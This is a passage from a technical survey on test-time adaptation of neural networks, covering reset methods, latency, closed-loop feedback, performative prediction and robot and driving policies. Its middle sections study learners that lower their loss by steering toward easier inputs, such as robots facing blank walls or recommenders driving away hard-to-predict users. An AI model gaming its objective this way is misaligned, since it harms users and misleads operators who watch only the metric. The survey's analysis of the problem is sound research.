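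ROID without full resets is slightly ahead of the original RDumb on all three levels. Adding ASR helps more than adding periodic resets, especially on Hard, though the advantage is under three points on the other two levels. EATA's 0.82% on Hard is far below the 8.7% that Press and colleagues reported for the same method on the same benchmark, so small differences between methods in separate papers mean little.

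ASR times its resets by averaging the network's scores over a batch, converting the average to probabilities, and measuring how concentrated they are. If the concentration rises above its long-term average, ASR resets the layers nearest the output, where errors from wrong labels tend to appear first. It resets more layers when the rise is larger. It also pulls the most important parameters back towards values learned from earlier conditions, so that a reset doesn't erase everything useful. In an ablation on CCC-Hard, replacing the adaptive timing with a fixed interval lowered accuracy from 21.36% to 17.16%, and resetting the whole network each time lowered it to 15.99%.

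A sudden block of one category also concentrates the predictions, and ASR can't distinguish that from collapse. Lim and colleagues argue that a reset is useful in either case, because updates from such a batch would be biased. They lowered the threshold to cause more false alarms, and accuracy improved. When they varied how long each corruption lasted, periodic resets made ROID slightly worse on the Hard level, while ASR improved it from 16.51% to 21.56%.

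RDumb does better in the comparison by Sójka and colleagues, published six months later, but that comparison doesn't include ROID or ASR. Over five long streams with batches of 64, RDumb had the best average accuracy, 53.3%, with EATA second at 50.5%. With batches of ten, RDumb averaged 46.2%, behind EATA at 47.6% and a contrastive method with a fixed teacher at 48.8%.

None of these methods is safe on every stream. In Lim and colleagues' tests, ASR lost accuracy as the batch size fell from 128 to 16. ROID, the basis of their best result, scored 0.1% with batches of one in Nielen and colleagues' tests, on both a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

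## The open-loop assumption and what feedback changes

In the collapse experiments, a model could label a thousand images in a row "geyser" without affecting which image came next. If a robot acts on a wrong prediction, however, it moves to a different place than it would have with the correct one, so the error changes what it sees next.

Koh and colleagues state the open-loop assumption more plainly than most papers do, restricting WILDS to "settings where the data distribution is independent of the model". The survey by Niu and colleagues defines test-time learning over a list of test inputs received in deployment and external feedback that may be empty. This definition doesn't rule out a closed loop, but it has no symbol for the model's effect on its next input.

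### Where the tests assume an open loop

The usual experiments build in the assumption in five ways.

- The inputs come from a stored dataset, which the experimenters play back as a stream. Nobody can store the inputs of a closed-loop system in advance, because they depend on what the model does.
- The experimenters choose the order, usually by shuffling. A robot sees things in the order in which it moves past them, and a mistake can leave it facing the same wall for minutes.
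- A model can answer again after an update at no cost. Offline Tent, for example, adapts to the whole target set before it gives its final answers. A car can't go back and take a bend again with better parameters.
- The stream waits for each update to finish, however long it takes.
- The score is the average accuracy over all inputs, so every mistake counts the same and has no later consequences. On a road, one early mistake can change every later image or end the drive.

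Comparing methods is also harder without a stored stream. Two methods that start in the same place soon see different inputs, so researchers have to compare the outcomes of complete runs, such as whether a robot finished its task, and repeat the runs many times.

### What a late prediction costs

Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, measured what happens when data keeps arriving while the model is still adapting. They tested nine methods on ImageNet-C at severity 5, using a ResNet-50 and batches of 64. On their graphics card, the frozen network took about 39 milliseconds per batch and Tent took 97. Tent's predictions were ready after 41 milliseconds, but the network couldn't start on the next batch until the gradient step finished 56 milliseconds later.

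In the strictest test, a new batch arrives every 39.9 milliseconds. When the network is free, it processes the newest batch, and any batch it missed scores zero. The overall score is therefore the share of batches processed multiplied by the accuracy on those batches.

| Method | Time per batch | Batches answered | Accuracy on those | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 38.7 ms | 100% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
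| New normalisation statistics | 41.1 ms | 97.2% | 31.7% | 30.8% |
| Tent | 97.1 ms | 41.2% | 40.3% | 16.6% |
| EATA without its anchor | 97.7 ms | 41.0% | 45.6% | 18.7% |
| SAR | 195.2 ms | 20.6% | 37.6% | 7.8% |

Tent was more than twice as accurate as the frozen network on the batches it answered, but it left so many unanswered that its overall score was lower. It would have needed about 44% accuracy on the batches it answered to match the frozen network's overall score. Recomputing the normalisation statistics, which needs no gradient step, gave the best overall score.

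CMF was the most accurate method on ten of the 15 corruptions when there was no time limit. Sreeram and colleagues also tested each corruption under 16 forms and degrees of time pressure, and CMF lost 211 of the 240 comparisons. As the pressure eased, the timed ranking of methods became more like the untimed one. The average rank correlation between the two was −0.19 in the strictest test and 0.97 when a new batch arrived every 160 milliseconds.

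Another test allowed one second of extra computing time per corruption and then froze the parameters. Tent used up its second within about 20 batches, and its accuracy on the remaining batches was 0.1%. Sreeram and colleagues attribute this to normalisation statistics that had not settled. A version of SHOT that kept the statistics from training stayed at 32.2%. Stopping the updates can therefore be harmful, because it can leave the model half-adapted.

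The streams in these tests are still fixed, so a slow method misses batches but doesn't change their contents. In a car, a delay would also change the images that follow. At 20 metres per second, the car travels 1.1 metres during Tent's gradient step, which delays the next steering command by the same distance.

### Two meanings of "closed loop"

Like Wang's thesis, some papers on test-time adaptation use "closed loop" to mean a loop inside the method. In *Boost Test-Time Performance with Closed-Loop Inference* (2022), Niu, Wu and colleagues pick out the images on which a classifier has low confidence. They group similar ones, train the network further on labelled source images from the ten most probable categories, and classify the uncertain images again. This raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 69.76% to 72.20%.

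In *Rapid Network Adaptation*, Yeo, Kar and colleagues use a small controller network that receives an error signal during deployment and adjusts the main network in response. When the task is to estimate distances in a picture, the signal can be a few distances calculated from several views of the same scene. They also adapted a distance model to blurred pictures by gradient descent on three signals: these calculated distances, entropy and an edge-prediction task. All three surrogate losses fell, but only the calculated distances reduced the true error.

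In both papers, the images stay the same whatever the network predicts. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, use definitions from dynamical systems theory. They call a system closed-loop when its output returns as an input to one of its parts. They call a model that retrains on new data an open-loop system with memory if those data don't depend on its decisions. Tent running on stored photographs fits this second description, with the adapted parameters as the memory.

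A model that adapts while controlling its own inputs has two feedback loops, one through its parameters and one through the world. Ji, Xia and colleagues (2026) point out in *VANE* that an update changes a robot's actions, and therefore the observations that would later show whether the update was good. A frozen policy has only the loop through the world. Its actions still affect what it observes, but its response to a given observation never changes.

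### The part of the gradient that adaptation leaves out

Let ψ(x, θ) be the surrogate loss on input x for a model with parameters θ, and let q(x) be the probability of receiving that input. In an open loop, adaptation tries to lower the average loss

L(θ) = Σ q(x) ψ(x, θ)

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. The average of ∇ψ(x, θ) over a batch is an estimate of the gradient.

In a closed loop, the probabilities depend on the parameters too. If we write them as q_θ(x), the product rule gives

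∇L(θ) = Σ q_θ(x) ∇ψ(x, θ) + Σ ψ(x, θ) ∇q_θ(x)

The first sum, the loss term, is the parameters' effect on the loss for the inputs the model already gets. The second sum, the data term, is their effect on which inputs it gets. Tent, test-time training and the other methods described so far follow only the loss term.

Suppose a warehouse robot spends half its time facing blank walls, where its prediction entropy averages 0.1, and half facing crowded shelves, where it averages 1.2. A small update lowers the entropy on shelves by 0.02. It also changes how the robot moves, so it faces walls 55% of the time. The added confidence on shelves lowers the average loss by about 0.01, and the extra time at the walls lowers it by about 0.055.

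An entropy step doesn't account for the larger of these effects. The method would make the same update even if that update turned the robot towards the shelves instead. The average entropy would then rise, although the model had become no less confident on any view. An operator who watches only the average can't tell whether the model or its surroundings changed.

Even q_θ(x) is a simplification, because it depends only on the current parameters. Right after an update, the robot's position still depends on actions it chose using earlier parameters.

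### Steering towards easier inputs

Adding the data term would make the gradient correct for the average loss, but it would also reward the robot for facing the wall. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes this problem in a news recommender that predicts what its users will click. The recommender can become more accurate by learning to predict its users better, or by driving away the users who are hard to predict.

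An auto-induced distributional shift is a change in the data caused by an algorithm's own behaviour. Such a shift isn't always bad. For example, a collision alarm that works well prevents the crashes it predicts, which is its purpose. Pagan and colleagues give a more troubling example, a speech recogniser that works poorly for non-native speakers. If those speakers stop using it, the recogniser receives only native speech, and its average confidence may well rise even though it has learned nothing.

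Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive is hidden from a learner when the learner behaves as if the incentive were absent. They test for this with a small task in which the learner predicts two random numbers at each step. Both numbers have an average of zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no randomness at the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the other number's whole variance from the error at the next step.

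Ordinary stochastic gradient descent almost always passed the test by keeping its predictions near zero. Its gradient covers only the current loss and so omits the data term. The result changed when Krueger and colleagues added population-based training, an outer loop that runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. Learners that had made their own later task easier scored better and spread through the population, even though the loss had not changed.

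An outer loop isn't always necessary. In a second test, cooperating lowers the learner's reward now and raises it at the next step, and the learner should consider only the present. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, cooperated 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs, although its settings gave future rewards no weight. Because the learner rarely changed its behaviour, it mostly cooperated just after it had already cooperated, when rewards were higher, which made cooperation look better than it was.

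In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service, the outer loop made recommenders more accurate, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly capable before it can exploit the effect. The simulation was simple and its designers specified how users would respond, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in a real service.

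Moving the learners between copies of the environment meant that the benefit of an easier future went to a different learner. This nearly removed the problem in the two small tests but didn't work well in the news service.

The incentive probably stays hidden in methods such as Tent, since each step uses only the loss on the current batch. But the people who run these methods could reveal it. If the operator of a robot fleet regularly copies the parameters of the robots with the lowest average entropy to all the others, this creates an outer loop that favours robots facing walls, even if every robot takes only ordinary entropy steps.

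Whether to include the data term, which accounts for the effect of actions on later inputs, depends on what the loss measures. If the loss counts failed deliveries, a robot that lowers it by learning to take the well-lit corridor has become better at its task. Reinforcement learning includes the data term for this reason. If the loss is the entropy of the robot's predictions, the robot can lower it by going where those predictions are confident, even if it delivers nothing.

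### Performative prediction

Performative prediction is the study of models whose predictions change the data they are meant to predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives the example of a navigation app after a concert. If the app names a small country road as the fastest way home and enough drivers take it, the road fills up and the prediction becomes wrong. A prediction can also make itself more likely to come true. For example, a bank may charge more interest to a customer whom its model rates as risky, which makes the customer more likely to default.

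*Performative Prediction* (2020), by Perdomo and colleagues, introduced the mathematical framework. Its central object is the distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data after someone deploys a model with parameters θ. With a loss ℓ(z, θ) on data point z, there are two kinds of solution:

- A model is performatively stable if it has the lowest average loss of all models on the data that its own deployment produces. Retraining it on those data changes nothing.
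- A model is performatively optimal if its average loss on its own data is lower than any other model's average loss on the data which that other model would produce.

At a stable point in the interior of the parameter space, the loss term of the gradient is zero, whereas at an optimal one the sum of the loss term and the data term is zero. An operator can check stability with data from a single deployment, but, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, checking optimality requires knowing how the data would change under every other model.

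The usual procedure is to deploy a model, collect the new data, retrain the model on them and deploy it again. If the model's influence on the data is weak enough, and the loss meets certain conditions, repeating this leads to a stable point.

Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, extended the framework to data that change for outside reasons as well. In round t, the data come from the mixture

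Dₜ(θ) = (1 − α) D(θ) + α Pₜ

where D(θ) responds to the model and Pₜ doesn't. The first part represents endogenous shift and the second exogenous shift. Lee and Zrnic proved that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between the model's parameters and the stable point by at most

(1 − α) ε β / μ

The symbols have the following meanings:

- α is the share of the data that comes from outside the loop. Lee and Zrnic let it vary from round to round, but it is constant here.
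- ε is the sensitivity of the data to the model, meaning the greatest distance that the distribution D(θ) can move for each unit of change in the parameters.
- β is the most that the gradient of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit.
- μ is the least curvature of the loss as the parameters vary. It must be positive, so the loss has to curve upwards everywhere, a property called strong convexity.

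If the factor is below 1, the distance shrinks in every round. Outside data make this condition easier to meet because they reduce the share of data the model can influence. But if the outside data keep changing, the stable point keeps moving and the model lags behind it.

Lee and Zrnic simulated both cases with records of credit-card customers, some of whom change their finances to improve their scores. When the outside data stayed fixed, using a larger share of it kept the model's loss closer to the loss at the stable point. When the outside data changed at random in every round, a smaller share was better.

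Test-time adaptation usually takes one gradient step at a time, whereas retraining fits the model completely in each round. That difference alone doesn't break the guarantee. Lee and Zrnic proved a similar result for single steps of a suitable size, under the same limit on ε, if the gradient also changes smoothly with the parameters.

Reaching the optimal point requires estimating the data term. One algorithm that Lee and Zrnic analyse deploys two slightly different models, for example to two halves of the users, and moves towards the one with the lower loss. Their bound on its excess loss grows with the number of parameters, so the approach is unattractive for a network with thousands of adjustable scales and shifts. It also doesn't suit a single robot, which can't try two models in the same situation.

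### A worked example

Suppose a model predicts the same number, θ, for every data point z. The loss is ½(z − θ)², so the best θ for any fixed dataset is its mean. Deploying the model changes the mean of the data to 1 + εθ. This loss has μ = 1 and β = 1, so the contraction factor is (1 − α)ε. The table shows four rounds of retraining, starting from θ = 0.

| Setting | Retraining rule | θ in successive rounds | Result |
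|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5, no outside data | θ ← 1 + 0.5θ | 0, 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | converges to 2 |
| ε = 1.2, no outside data | θ ← 1 + 1.2θ | 0, 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 | diverges |
| ε = 1.2, half outside data with mean 0 | θ ← 0.5 + 0.6θ | 0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.98, 1.09 | converges to 1.25 |

With ε = 0.5, each round of retraining halves the model's distance to the stable point at 2. With ε = 1.2, there is a stable point at −5, but each round multiplies the model's distance from it by 1.2. Giving half the weight to outside data reduces this factor to 0.6, so retraining converges again.

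The model can converge without reaching the best result. In the last row, the responsive half of the data has a mean of 2.5 at the stable point and the outside half has a mean of 0, so a single prediction of 1.25 fits neither well. Excluding the random variation within each half, which no θ can remove, the average loss is 0.78. The optimal θ is about −0.19, with a loss of 0.24. The loss is lower mainly because this θ brings the means of the two halves closer together, to 0.77 and 0, which makes the data easier to predict. If z were the price of a house or a student's grade, the operator might not want the model to lower it to make it easier to predict.

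A penalty on large parameters can also restore convergence. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studied squared loss with a penalty of strength δ, which changes the rule in this example to

θ ← (1 + εθ) / (1 + δ)

Retraining then converges if ε lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ. With ε = 1.2 and δ = 1, the rule is θ ← 0.5 + 0.6θ, the same rule as when half the data comes from outside. EATA's penalty for moving away from the original weights works similarly, although Hardt's proof doesn't cover it.

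Hardt calls the part of the data that doesn't depend on the model, here the constant 1, a stable signal. Penalised retraining finds its direction even when the feedback is much stronger than the signal, but the penalty changes the size of the answer.

An operator could also estimate the strength of the feedback from the model's movements. In the sequence 0, 0.5, 0.8, the changes are 0.5 and 0.3. Dividing the second change by the first gives 0.6, and multiplying that by 1 + δ gives ε = 1.2. Hardt shows that this calculation can fail when the environment is changing for other reasons, as it usually is when someone wants to adapt a model.

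### Why the guarantee doesn't cover entropy

Plotted against the log-odds of two categories, entropy curves downwards around its peak, so the strong convexity constant μ can't be positive. *Performative Prediction* shows that without strong convexity, retraining isn't guaranteed to converge, however smooth the loss and however small the model's influence on the data.

Deep networks violate strong convexity in the parameters even with ordinary losses, because their outputs depend on their parameters in complicated ways. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids this problem by requiring strong convexity in the model's predictions instead. Squared error meets that requirement, but entropy doesn't, because its second derivative with respect to the probability p is −1/(p(1 − p)), which is negative everywhere. The pseudo-label loss also fails, because it has a peak at p = 0.5,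 where the label switches.

Entropy minimisation also updates the model without using true outcomes, so they can't correct its errors. In the worked example, by contrast, the operator sees the true values of z after each round and moves θ towards them.

A fully collapsed model has zero entropy even on data its own actions produce, so it is performatively stable and performatively optimal for this loss. A proof that entropy minimisation converges to a performatively stable or optimal point would therefore not protect against collapse.

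Rotation and reconstruction losses rule out that solution, but they still require backpropagation through a deep network. A robot could also lower them by finding easier inputs. For example, a blank wall is simple to reconstruct.

The basic theory also has no memory, so the environment, as Kehrenberg and colleagues put it, always reacts to a model as if it were the first one deployed. In a physical system, the effects of earlier models remain. If an adapted model drives a car off the road, restoring the original parameters doesn't put the car back. Other researchers have added memory, but Lee and Zrnic describe their own assumptions about the loss and the data as fairly restrictive. For adapting networks, the contraction factor therefore helps explain what makes feedback dangerous, but it doesn't give operators a limit they can calculate.

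### When the assumption is harmless

The open-loop assumption holds exactly for the archived X-rays, and it is a reasonable approximation when feedback is weak. An app that labels holiday photographs may encourage people to take a few more pictures of things it recognises, but most of their pictures would be the same without it. In this case, ε is small and α is close to 1.

*Self-Generated Feedback Destabilizes Test-Time Training* (Luo, Li and Ghanem, 2026) separates the effect of feedback from the effect of updating. A language model wrote a long text in chunks and took a gradient step on each chunk before writing the next. By the end, it had become worse at predicting text written by people. When a frozen copy wrote the chunks instead, more than 98% of the damage disappeared, although the model still updated after every chunk.

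Outside data helped there too, but its timing mattered as well as its amount. Luo and colleagues replaced 31% of the chunks with human-written text. About 6% of the damage remained when they spaced these chunks evenly, compared with about 60% when they grouped them in bursts separated by up to 12 of the model's own chunks. The same average α can therefore include long stretches in which the model learns only from its own output.

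Slow feedback is harmless if updates are discarded before they affect the data the model receives. A model at a screening clinic may take months to influence which patients doctors refer. If the clinic restores the original parameters every evening, the model never adapts to data that its earlier updates helped to produce. The original model still influences referrals, but it would do so without adaptation too. If the clinic keeps the updates, the model eventually adapts to data they helped to produce.

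Feedback that works against a prediction can also make retraining diverge. The navigation app has this kind of feedback, because recommending a road makes it slower. In the worked example, such feedback corresponds to a negative ε. Retraining converges to about 0.67 when ε = −0.5, but when ε = −1.2 it overshoots by more each time, giving 0, 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.49.

In a robot or a car, the feedback is strong and fast, because each action affects the camera images within a fraction of a second.

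## Adapting robots and self-driving cars while they act

When a robot adapts while it works, each update can change its next action. The action changes what the camera sees, and the method computes the next update from that new image. Hansen, Jangir and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Supervised Policy Adaptation During Deployment*, wrote one turn of this loop as three steps:

sₜ ∼ p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

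θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − ∇L(sₜ; θₜ₋₁)

aₜ = π(sₜ; θₜ)

The robot's observation s depends on its previous action a. The method takes a gradient step on the surrogate loss L for that observation, and the policy π then uses the updated parameters θ to choose the next action. With a stored dataset, the observation wouldn't depend on the robot's actions.

A bad update can therefore make the robot act worse, and the observations that follow may be less useful for the next update. But if an update steadies a stumbling robot, its next observations look more like those from training, and the model handles them better.

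### Errors that compound without any updates

A policy's mistakes can affect its later inputs even when its weights are frozen. In imitation learning, a policy learns to copy the recorded actions of an expert, such as a human driver. If it steers slightly wrong, the car reaches a position the expert was never in, so the policy has few examples to go by and is more likely to err again. Researchers call this compounding error.

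Suppose a policy errs on one step in 1,000 while it is on the expert's path, and never recovers from its first error. A run of 100 steps then has 4.9 bad steps on average, compared with 0.1 if every observation came from a stored recording. For a run of 200 steps, the averages are 18.8 and 0.2. Doubling the length almost quadruples the bad steps because the policy has more chances to leave the path and more time to spend off it. Real policies often recover, so this is the worst case.

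Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell helped develop the theory of compounding error and a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts, an expert labels the situations it gets into with the right actions, and the learner also trains on those labels. DAgger needs an expert to provide the labels, and a deployed robot doesn't have one.

In *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in UniAD, a network that plans a car's path from camera images. They reconstructed recorded streets in 3D to render views from places the original car had never been. On the recorded route, UniAD predicted almost equally well from rendered and real images. When its own plans moved the car, its errors were much larger, and the difference grew the further ahead it predicted.

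### Predicting the robot's own actions

Hansen and colleagues wanted a surrogate loss with a direct connection to movement. After each step, a robot has an image from before and one from after, and it knows which action it took in between. An inverse-dynamics model predicts that action from the two images:

L = ‖aₜ − g(f(sₜ), f(sₜ₊₁))‖²

Here f is the feature extractor, which the policy also uses, and g is the branch that predicts the action. The network learned its main task and the surrogate task together, as in the original test-time training. During deployment, one gradient step per time step updated f and g, while the policy layers that turn features into actions stayed fixed.

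A network trained to predict the next features instead of the action could do so perfectly by making every feature zero. Features that are always zero contain no information about the action, so the inverse-dynamics loss rules out this collapse. However, the action would also be easy to predict if the robot always made the same movement. The gradient step doesn't push the policy towards that directly, because it treats the recorded action as fixed and omits the data term.

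Adaptation improved results in 31 of 36 test environments. Most of the simulated tests changed how a scene looked, for example with random colours or a video playing in the background. In seven of the nine tasks with random colours, keeping the updates worked better than discarding them after every step. Hansen and colleagues also ran seven tasks for ten times their usual length. Adaptation still helped in six of them, and it raised a simulated walker's total reward from 3,830 to 5,505.

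They then moved policies trained in simulation to a real robot arm. The table gives success rates for touching a target and for pushing a cube onto it. Both columns use the same network, which learned the inverse-dynamics task during training.

| Real-robot test | Frozen | Adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Reach, patterned tablecloth | 56% | 80% |
| Reach, disco lights | 88% | 92% |
| Push, plain table | 92% | 100% |
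| Push, patterned tablecloth | 64% | 88% |
| Push, disco lights | 72% | 84% |

Each figure comes from 25 attempts, so the largest gains are six more successes. But all five differences were gains, and the tablecloth changed the friction as well as the view.

The same loss made the agent much worse at a different task, finding objects in a three-dimensional maze. Adaptation lowered its average score from 239 to −460 under new lighting and from −47 to −530 with a new floor. An agent moving at random scored about −900. When Hansen and colleagues used rotation prediction instead, adaptation improved the score in all four altered mazes, raising it from −84 to 312 under new lighting.

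They suggest that navigation depends on understanding a scene, which rotation prediction teaches better, and that inverse dynamics is too easy when there are only a few possible actions. This is the problem of gradient alignment again. Feedback may have made it worse, because once the agent navigated badly, it also collected different images for its next updates. The experiment can't separate the effects of poor alignment and feedback.

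### Tuning a prompt on stored attempts

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In *TTT-VLA*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted one of these, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence. They added a latent prompt, a short block of learned numbers that the network reads alongside the instruction, and updated only this block.

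The surrogate task is to predict the position of the robot's hand and the state of its gripper from the camera image, the instruction and the latent prompt. The robot's own sensors supply the correct values. To predict these well, the network has to infer where things are in the scene and how this particular robot is built, both of which also matter for choosing movements.

Zhang and colleagues trained on recordings of real robots and tested in simulation. The table gives success rates for π0.5 after ordinary fine-tuning, after training with a latent prompt, and after latent-prompt training followed by adaptation.

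| Test | Ordinary π0.5 | Latent prompt, frozen | Latent prompt, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX arm | 51.1% | 63.5% | 67.4% |
| Google robot, scenes matched to reality | 67.5% | 68.9% | 72.4% |
| Google robot, varied scenes | 58.1% | 58.6% | 60.1% |
| WidowX arm, trained on nine kinds of robot | 22.8% | 28.5% | 31.6% |

Adaptation adds 1.5 to 3.9 points, the difference between the last two columns. On the WidowX arm, about three quarters of the total improvement came from training with the latent prompt.

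The average gain of 3.9 points is also the net result of changes in both directions. Over 800 paired attempts on the WidowX arm, adaptation turned 145 failures into successes and 114 successes into failures. Some of these changes are due to chance, because the policy samples its movements at random. If each of the 259 changes had been equally likely to go either way, a difference of at least 31 would still have occurred about 6% of the time. Results also improved on the other three tests, so the effect is probably real but small.

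When adaptation helped, it usually changed one decision. In one attempt to pick up a carrot, the robot moved almost identically with and without adaptation until the gripper closed. The unadapted policy then kept pushing down towards the table, as if it hadn't detected the grasp, while the adapted one lifted the carrot.

The main version of TTT-VLA avoids most of the feedback loop between updates and observations. It first stores about 800 attempts by the original policy, both successful and failed. It then trains a prompt on this fixed collection for 500 gradient steps, in batches of 128, and the robot acts with the resulting prompt. The new prompt affects what the robot sees afterwards, but the system doesn't use those observations for another update.

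Zhang and colleagues also tried updating after every new sample while the robot worked. Success fell sharply, and the prompt sometimes collapsed. They think the batch size was the main cause, since one sample gives a very noisy gradient. But the online version presumably also trained on data that its earlier updates had influenced. Repeating the single-sample updates on the stored attempts would show how much of the damage came from this feedback rather than the batch size.

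TTT-VLA has not been tested on a real robot. A robot would have to make hundreds of attempts in the new environment before it improved, and the optimisation after those attempts took 15 to 30 minutes on eight high-end graphics cards.

### Raising a critic's estimate of value

Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, updated the policies of walking robots on board while the robots operated. Their method, TEMPO, uses the critic, a second network that many reinforcement-learning methods train together with the policy and that developers usually discard after training. The critic estimates Q(o, a), the total future reward from taking action a after observation o.

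In the simplest version, called QMAX, the critic stays frozen and the policy changes so that the critic rates its actions more highly. TEMPO makes two additions, and its loss is

L = −(1/B) Σ [Q(oᵢ, π(oᵢ)) + λ H(Z(oᵢ, π(oᵢ)))]

Z is the critic's predicted probability distribution over possible future rewards, and Q is its mean. H is the entropy of Z, and λ is the weight on that entropy, set to 0.5.

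TEMPO raises the entropy of the critic's distribution over rewards, whereas Tent lowers the entropy of a model's answers. Raising the critic's entropy makes the policy less likely to pursue values about which the critic is too certain. In a simulated test on rocky ground with 5 kg on the robot's torso, the critic's entropy started at 1.15, fell to 1.05 with QMAX and rose to 1.41 with TEMPO.

The second addition is a memory of up to about 16,000 observations that favours those with a low predicted value, such as moments when the robot slips. Every 128 control steps, TEMPO takes one gradient step on about 2,000 of them, mostly the hard ones. This keeps a stretch of smooth walking from displacing the moments that need correction.

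A critic is better suited to a closed loop than prediction entropy. It estimates the rewards that follow an action, which includes estimating how the action affects later observations. But it learned from a robot carrying no weight on flat ground, so its estimates can be wrong for a robot with a weight on its leg.

The policies had learned to walk only on flat ground, with constant friction and load. In simulation, the robot's actions determined every later observation, and its rewards served only to score the result. Tent failed on rocky terrain, although Alfarra and colleagues show this only in a graph and give no numbers. They also treat their policy as deterministic, meaning it outputs a single action without probabilities, so it's unclear how closely their version of Tent matches the original.

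They give TEMPO's largest gain as 80% in the abstract and 50% in the introduction. The tables of results contain gains on both sides of these figures:

| Simulated test | Frozen | QMAX | TEMPO | TEMPO's gain over frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go2, 4 kg on one lower leg | 15.3 | 16.5 | 17.9 | 17% |
| Go2, rocky ground (10 cm) | 7.0 | 9.0 | 11.5 | 64% |
| Go2, 5 kg on torso and rocky ground | 7.8 | 9.9 | 14.6 | 87% |
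| Go2, average of eight combined shifts | 11.2 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 26% |
| G1 humanoid, 5 kg on torso | 10.0 | 17.4 | 18.5 | 85% |

The 80% roughly matches the largest gains, while the average over combined shifts was 26%. The 50% may be the 49.8% average for the four combinations with a weight on the torso. The largest percentage gains also start from very low scores. The Go2, a four-legged robot, scored 25.6 on flat ground with no load. Relative to that score, TEMPO recovered a little under 40% of the lost reward with 5 kg on the torso and rocky ground. With the same load on the most slippery floor, the frozen policy scored 4.2 and TEMPO scored 5.6, recovering about 7% of the lost reward.

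The memory contributed more than the entropy term. On 10 cm rocks, QMAX scored 9.0, and the score rose to 10.6 with entropy alone, 11.3 with the memory alone, and 11.5 with both. Across the six conditions in this comparison, adding entropy to the memory raised the score by only 0.1 to 0.5. The entropy term may also carry a risk that average scores don't show, because it draws the policy towards actions the critic is uncertain about, and a walking robot can fall.

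Pulling the policy back towards its original behaviour, much as EATA's anchor does, lowered performance here. With 4 kg on one leg, QMAX's score fell steadily from 16.8 to 15.6 as the pull became stronger. TEMPO did not need this protection in these tests. After a series of increasingly severe shifts, the adapted policy walked as well as the original as soon as it returned to flat ground.

To test the method on a real robot, Alfarra and colleagues attached weights to the lower part of both left legs of a Go2. The robot adapted for four minutes using its own four processor cores, one of which handled the updates. At the schedule used in simulation, four minutes allows fewer than 100 gradient steps. They then gave the robot five commands for forward or backward speed and turning, ran five three-second trials of each, and scored how closely it matched the commanded speed. The average score rose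 from 89.8 to 98.7 out of 150, a gain of 10%.

The score rose for all five commands, from 93.2 to 95.2 for slow forward walking and from 98.7 to 113.5 for walking backwards at the same speed. This is direct evidence that a robot can improve by updating its policy on observations produced by its own actions. But the scored walking lasted only 75 seconds per version, on one robot with one kind of load, so we can't infer much from it about hours of continuous updating. TEMPO applies each update immediately, whereas Ji and colleagues' VANE delays committing to an update.

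### Making a driving planner more decisive

Hydra-MDP, a leading planner in 2024, plans a self-driving car's next few seconds by scoring a fixed set of 8,192 possible paths and choosing the best. In *Centaur*, Sima, Chitta and colleagues (2025) noticed that this resembles classification, so the planner could use an entropy loss.

Entropy over all 8,192 scores would be misleading, because the set contains many nearly identical paths. There are more of these in some directions, such as straight ahead, and their shared score would look like indecision. Centaur therefore measures uncertainty between directions:

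1. It draws 100 candidate paths, favouring those that score well on average in the training data.
2. It sorts them into five groups: sharp left, slight left, forward, slight right and sharp right.
3. It adds up the planner's scores in each group and divides by the total, which gives five probabilities.
4. It computes the entropy of these five probabilities, which is at most log 5 ≈ 1.61.

Centaur computes the gradient of this entropy for each camera frame, averages the gradients from the last four frames, and takes one gradient step before the next plan. The step changes only the layers that score the paths. It needs only past frames, so a second processor could compute it while the first one plans.

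Suppose one slight-left path scores 0.95 and the other 19 in its group score 0.2, while 20 slight-right paths all score 0.8. Hydra-MDP picks the path with the highest score, which is the one on the left. The group totals are 4.75 for slight left and 16 for slight right, so lowering the entropy favours slight right and reduces the scores on the left, including the outlier's. Sima and colleagues show this happening at a roundabout, where the original planner would have turned left into oncoming traffic. But totals also favour groups with more candidates, so lowering the entropy can reinforce the usual direction when an unusual one is correct.

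They tested Centaur on navtest, a set of 12,146 moments from recorded drives. Its main score is

NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 2 C + 5 EP) / 12

where NC stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision, C for comfort and EP for progress. Hydra-MDP scored 90.3 and Centaur 92.6, compared with 94.8 for the human drivers. The time-to-collision part improved most, from 93.9 to 98.0, while progress slipped from 86.5 to 85.9. A conventional safeguard, which replaced uncertain plans with a cautious standard path, scored 63 to 66 because the car hardly moved.

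Centaur scored 92.1 on the official leaderboard, averaged over three training runs. A version that grouped paths by their predicted scores instead of their direction scored 91.9, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. Most of the gain therefore comes from lowering the planner's uncertainty, and grouping paths into five directions adds little.

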